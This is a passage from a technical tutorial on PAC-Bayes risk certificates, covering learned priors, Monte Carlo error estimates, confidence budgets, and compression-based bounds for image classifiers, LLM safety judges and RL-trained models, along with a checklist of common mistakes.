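where D is the total length of the completed cycles. One of their examples is a queue in which each customer needs two time slots of service. If a customer arrives in each slot with probability ¼, the mean cycle length is 1.5 and the mean squared length is 4.5. With a million observations, 100 nats and δ = 0.05, the main term is 0.025, compared with 0.0072 for independent data. Dependence accounts for a factor of √3. The other factor of 2 arises because the proof bounds each difference by the cycle's full length in both directions.

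The bound includes the expected contribution of cycles longer than u, which is not observable. This term is the same for every posterior, so an algorithm can ignore it when minimising the bound, but a complete numerical guarantee requires an assumption about long cycles. If the probability of a cycle longer than t falls exponentially in t, the term is of order (ln n)/n. If it falls only as t^(−a) with a between 1 and 2, the term can be as large as the rest of the bound, and the rate for a fixed model slows to n^(−(a−1)/a).

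Banerjee and Alquier also prove that, for cycles of mean length m with a suitable moment of order above 2, the best possible error for a fixed model is of order √(m/n). At this rate, n dependent observations give about the same accuracy as n/m independent ones.

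## Compute a certificate for a trained model

A certificate is a numerical upper limit on a trained model's error on new data. For a neural network, it usually comes from the binary KL bound. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard procedure, parts of which go back to Langford and Caruana (2001).

1. Choose a prior. Each weight gets an independent Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s₀. Its centre μ₀ is either the weight's random starting value or a value learned from part of the data.

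2. Train the posterior. This is also Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each weight, and it starts out equal to the prior. At each step, the algorithm draws one set of weights and adjusts the means and standard deviations to lower a bound on the loss. An error count has no useful gradient, so training uses a smoother loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

3. Compute the KL term. With independent weights, it is the sum over all weights of ln(s₀/s) + (s² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2s₀²) − ½.

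4. Estimate the posterior's average training error by drawing networks from it.

5. Invert the binary KL to get the limit on the error on new data.

The KL term grows quickly in a large network. With a million weights and s₀ = 0.03, moving the whole vector of means a distance of only 0.42 gives a KL of about 100 nats, even if the posterior keeps the prior's standard deviations. Leaving the means in place but making every standard deviation 1% larger than the prior's also gives about 100 nats.

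### Learn the prior from part of the data

Random starting weights are usually far from good ones, so a prior centred on them gives a large KL term. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues instead train the prior's centre on half of the examples. The posterior can be trained on all the examples, but the certificate uses only the half not used for the prior, with the training error measured on that half and n equal to its size. This keeps the prior independent of the evaluation data, as the proof requires, without a privacy argument.

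Splitting the data helps if the KL term falls enough to outweigh the smaller n. In the running example, a training error of 2% and a KL term of 100 nats gave a limit of 4.8%. If the hospital trains the prior on 5,000 of its 10,000 patients and the training error stays at 2%, the limit is below 4.8% whenever the KL term is below 46 nats. At 10 nats, the limit is 3.4%. With 8,000 patients used for the prior, the KL term has to be below 14 nats for the split to help.

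*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that learned priors give consistently tight certificates on six data sets, and that regularising the prior is important. *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (2024) uses 80% of the data for the prior by default.

### Estimate the training error by sampling

Nobody can compute the exact average training error of all the networks in a Gaussian posterior. Instead, the analyst draws m networks and averages their errors. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

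kl(average error of the drawn networks ‖ posterior's training error) ≤ ln(2/δ′)/m.

Inverting this gives an upper limit on the training error, which goes into the main bound. If the drawn networks have an average error of 2% and δ′ = 0.01, the limit is 10.2% for 100 networks, 3.8% for 1,000, 2.5% for 10,000 and 2.12% for 150,000. With few draws, this step can loosen the certificate more than the KL term does.

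The inequality also holds if each network classifies only one randomly chosen training example, because each result is still an independent value between 0 and 1 with the same mean. An analyst therefore needs only 150,000 classifications for 150,000 draws, instead of running every network on the whole data set.

### Add up the budget for δ

A choice the analyst makes after seeing the evaluation data needs a share of δ if it affects the prior or selects between separately proved bounds. Choosing the posterior or its training settings does not need a share, because the bound holds for all posteriors at once.

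Suppose the hospital fixes 20 possible prior widths s₀ in advance and plans to report the smaller of the limits from the binary KL bound and a betting bound. The KL term is 100 nats, and 150,000 drawn networks have an average error of 2%.

| What could go wrong | Share of δ | Effect on the binary KL certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The drawn networks are unrepresentative of the posterior | 0.01 | Training error rises from 2% to 2.12% |
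| The patients are unrepresentative, for any of 20 widths and 2 bounds | 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 | Logarithmic term rises from 8.3 to 12.2 nats |
| Total | 0.05 | Limit rises from 4.8% to 5.0% |

Even with 150,000 sampled networks, most of the increase comes from the sampling. To tune the width during training, the analyst can use an infinite grid of widths and give the jth one a share proportional to 1/j². This adds 6.5 nats at the 20th width, compared with 3.0 for a list of 20 widths.

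### Certificates for image classifiers

Langford and Caruana computed their bounds for networks with two hidden units. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) extended the approach to networks with millions of parameters, trained on only tens of thousands of examples, by optimising the PAC-Bayes bound directly.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues refined the method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. Following Dziugaite and Roy, they drew 150,000 networks and set δ = 0.025 for the bound and δ′ = 0.01 for the draws, so the certificates hold with probability at least 0.965. The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network, with test errors for networks drawn from the posterior.

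| Centre of the prior | Training objective | KL term per example, in nats | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | PAC-Bayes bound | 0.104 | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Random weights | KL term scaled down | 0.395 | 36.5% | 1.5% |
| Learned on half the data | PAC-Bayes bound | 0.0001 | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| Learned on half the data | KL term scaled down | 0.040 | 5.4% | 1.04% |

When the prior was centred on random weights, the objective that gave the better certificate gave the worse classifier. Learning the prior removed most of this conflict, but the network at the learned prior's centre already had a test error of 1.04%, and the posterior barely moved from that centre.

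The figure of 1.55% is probably a little too low. The prior was trained on half of the images, so n should be 30,000. But for several of the networks with learned priors, the published training error, KL term and certificate agree with the formula only if n is about 60,000. With n = 30,000, the limit for the convolutional network would be 1.6% or 1.7%, depending on which n the published KL ratio uses.

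The certificates also leave out a union bound over training settings. Only the settings that affect the prior need to be counted, and the grids used by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues allow 210 combinations of those. Including them would add 5.3 nats and raise the limit by less than 0.1 percentage points. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues argue that even 42 million combinations would hardly matter, because they would add only 17.6 nats divided by 30,000. With a learned prior, however, 17.6 nats is more than the KL term and the logarithm together.

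Non-vacuous certificates are still difficult to obtain on harder image data sets without a learned prior. García-Pérez and colleagues obtained them on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, using networks of four and five layers. They believe these are the first such certificates from PAC-Bayes bounds with priors chosen without using the data. They report that the deeper networks in earlier work gave vacuous bounds with such priors.

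### Description length in place of the KL term

The analyst can avoid Monte Carlo sampling by certifying a single compressed network, whose training error can be computed directly. If a code represents the network in b bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, a prior can give the network a probability of at least 2⁻ᵇ. The KL term is then at most b ln 2 nats for a posterior that puts all its probability on that network. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used compressed size in this way for image classifiers in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*.

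The code for a fine-tuned language model only has to describe the change from the original model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix. On the paper's largest data set, LoRA updates take between 0.8 and 28 million bits to encode, and the resulting certificates are all vacuous.

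Lamb and colleagues therefore use a much smaller update, in which the layers share one scale factor. For a model with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters, the smallest version consists of one 2-bit number per layer and the shared 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in total. Encoding the update's length brings this to 91 bits, or 63 nats, not counting a few bits for the random seed and other settings. If the analyst picks the best of K configurations, recording the choice adds log₂ K bits, rounded up. A union bound would add the same amount without the rounding.

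The table gives the range of certificates that the shared-scale method produced at δ = 0.05 in tests on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Data set | Training examples | Limit on the error rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

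On BeaverTails, the compressed models' test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than that of models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA. Stronger compression stops helping when there is enough data. On the two smaller data sets, 2 bits per number gave the best average certificate, but 4 bits were better on the two larger ones, because rounding errors there worsened the certificate more than the saved bits improved it.

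In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply description length to a 4-billion-parameter model that learns from automatically checked answers. They first train a large update by reinforcement learning, then train a much smaller update to imitate it, and round the result to five levels. The bound depends only on the final model, so the size of the first update doesn't affect it.

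Zhu and colleagues' model also samples its answers randomly. They represent this randomness as noise drawn independently of the model, so each answer is a fixed function of the question, the noise and the model. They divide δ = 0.05 equally between three events: unrepresentative training questions, unrepresentative answers, and an unrepresentative subsample of 4,096 questions used to measure accuracy. Two would be enough, because the subsample and the noise are both drawn after training, and one use of Hoeffding's inequality can cover both.

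In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy of the small update and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The training sets contain from about 439,000 to 2.5 million questions.

An analyst can also certify a choice of prompt without changing the model's weights. Under a uniform prior over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the KL term for a 20-token prompt is 230 nats. If the prior is instead a language model that gives the prompt's tokens an average log-probability of −3, the KL term is 60 nats. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues that uninformative priors over prompts can give vacuous bounds on small data sets, and that more informative priors can tighten them.

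### The share due to log(1/δ)

The next table compares the confidence term with the KL term, or its substitute, in four of these certificates. The last row uses ln(3/δ) because of the three events, and its description length is inferred from the size of the published penalty.

| Certificate | KL term or description length, in nats | Confidence cost, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random prior | 6,230 | 3.7 |
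| MNIST, learned prior | about 3 to 6 | 3.7 |
| Safety classifier with an 80-bit update | 63 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics after reinforcement learning | about 5,000 | 4.1 |

The confidence term is negligible when the KL term is in the thousands of nats, but not when a learned prior has reduced the KL term to a few nats. It can also matter elsewhere in the calculation. In the mathematics example, the confidence term of 4.1 nats is insignificant beside the description length, but it adds an error margin of √(4.1/8,192), or 2.2 percentage points, when accuracy is measured on 4,096 questions.

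### Compare the certificate with a held-out test

A hospital can also set some patients aside, train on the rest, and test the finished model. The model is then fixed before it meets the test data, so there is no KL term:

kl(test error ‖ error on new data) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

where n is the number of test patients. An error of 3% on 2,000 patients certifies an error of at most 4.0% at δ = 0.05. An exact binomial calculation lowers this to about 3.7%. If the hospital tests 50 models on the same patients and keeps the best, a union bound raises the 4.0% to 4.6%, assuming the best one has an error of 3%.

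With a training error of 3% on all 10,000 patients and a KL term of 100 nats, the PAC-Bayes limit is 6.2%. To match the held-out limit of 4.0%, the KL term would have to be below 7 nats. Holding out 2,000 patients therefore gives a higher limit only if training on 8,000 instead of 10,000 raises the error by about two percentage points.

In the published experiments, held-out data would also have given limits close to the measured values. The MNIST network with a learned prior had a 1.27% error on the 30,000 evaluation images. A fixed network with the same error on those images would have a held-out limit of 1.44%. Zhu and colleagues could have held out 4,096 mathematics questions, less than 1% of the total, and certified an accuracy within 1.9 points of the measured one.

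Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates directly with held-out bounds. On Egida, the certificates were up to 27 points tighter when the held-out set was very small. But the held-out bounds became tighter once they used about 10% of the training data on the two small data sets, or 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the certificates and held-out bounds were always within 3 points of each other.

A KL-based certificate is still useful when labelled data are scarce, because the algorithm can train on every example and still produce a guarantee. The bound can also serve as a training objective, and may help to choose the algorithm's settings. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training data, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that settings with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. Lamb and colleagues had less success choosing configurations by certificate. For one model,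 this gave an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they used a 10% validation set.

Researchers also use these bounds to explain why networks generalise. A held-out test measures the error but doesn't relate it to any property of the network, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound shows that a small change from the prior is enough to limit overfitting. Lamb and colleagues found that shorter descriptions went with tighter certificates in 39 of 40 comparisons, though some of this agreement is automatic because description length is part of the formula. Ordinary LoRA had the longest descriptions but usually the lowest test errors. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a small generalisation gap does not explain why the training error is low.

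### Mistakes to check for

- The prior has seen the evaluation data. This can happen if the analyst tunes the prior's width on those data without a union bound, or if a pretrained model has already met the benchmark. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the original models' training data, but a certificate is invalid if they were.

- The formula uses the wrong n. After data splitting, n is the number of examples that the prior did not see.

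- The certificate covers a different loss. For the MNIST network with a learned prior, the limit on the rescaled cross-entropy loss is 0.0078, but the limit on the error rate is 1.55%.

- The analyst treats the average error of the drawn networks as exact. The limit on the training error must allow for sampling, with its own share of δ.

- A bound on a noisy model is quoted for the noiseless one. With random prior weights, the MNIST network at the posterior's mean had a test error of 2.6%, compared with 5.1% for drawn networks, but the certificate does not apply to it. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, state a standard bound for the noiseless network. It requires that, with probability at least ½, the noise changes no output by more than a quarter of a chosen margin. It also counts a training example as an error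 unless the correct class wins by that margin. In the running example, it limits the excess over this stricter training error to 0.43, compared with 0.073 for the noisy model.

- A surrogate's certificate is quoted for the original network. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, show how to transfer it by adding a limit on how often the two models disagree, measured on fresh unlabelled data. If the surrogate's limit is 5.0% and the models disagree on 1% of 2,000 unlabelled patients, the original network's limit is about 6.6%. With δ = 0.05 for each part, the total failure probability is 0.1.

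- An average bound is quoted for a single training run. As Bazinet and colleagues note, bounds based on conditional mutual information often hold only in expectation.

- A PAC-Bayes certificate is quoted for one drawn network, which needs a single-draw bound instead.

- The data have changed since certification. For a safety classifier, a new system prompt or a new version of the model it monitors can change the distribution of responses. The analyst then has to recompute the certificate on labelled examples from the new distribution.
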